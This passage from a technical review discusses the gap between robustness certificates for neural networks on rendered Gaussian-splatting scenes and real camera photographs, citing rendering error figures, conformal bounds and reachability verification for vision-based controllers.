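A certificate for a rendered scene applies to a photograph only if the renderer could have produced that photograph within the stated range. Ji's team list this as an assumption, but their scenes differ noticeably from the reference images. They report peak signal-to-noise ratios of 28.05 decibels for the Gaussian aeroplane and 24.70 for the truck, which correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 10 and 15 brightness steps. Both exceed the usual pixel-attack limit of 8. The proof does not show that the network gives the same answer for the photograph as for the render.

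One remedy would be to bound the rendering error and prove that the network is robust to it. An error of 10 steps in a 32 by 32 colour image is an L2 distance of about 2.2, more than four times the example limit of 0.5 given at the start. *QuantileGS* (2026) proposes conformal bounds on the colour errors of Gaussian splatting. Such bounds hold at a chosen rate for new cases that resemble the calibration cases, but an attacker may deliberately choose a case where they fail.

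Exposure, motion blur, a dirty lens or a passing shadow add further uncertainty because they can change the photograph without changing any parameter in the proof. An evaluator also needs evidence that the real camera stays within the certified range. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) works on a related problem, computing guaranteed bounds on a camera's position and orientation from the image.

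For a robot or vehicle, the proof must also cover the movements that follow from each image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound the camera image as a function of the system's state, so that existing tools can calculate which states the system might reach. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a learned model in place of the camera. It finds that a wide range of states gives loose pixel bounds, and therefore loose bounds on the controller's actions, so it chooses where to divide the range according to the effect on those actions. Such a safety proof holds for the real system only if the learned model's images match the camera's closely enough.
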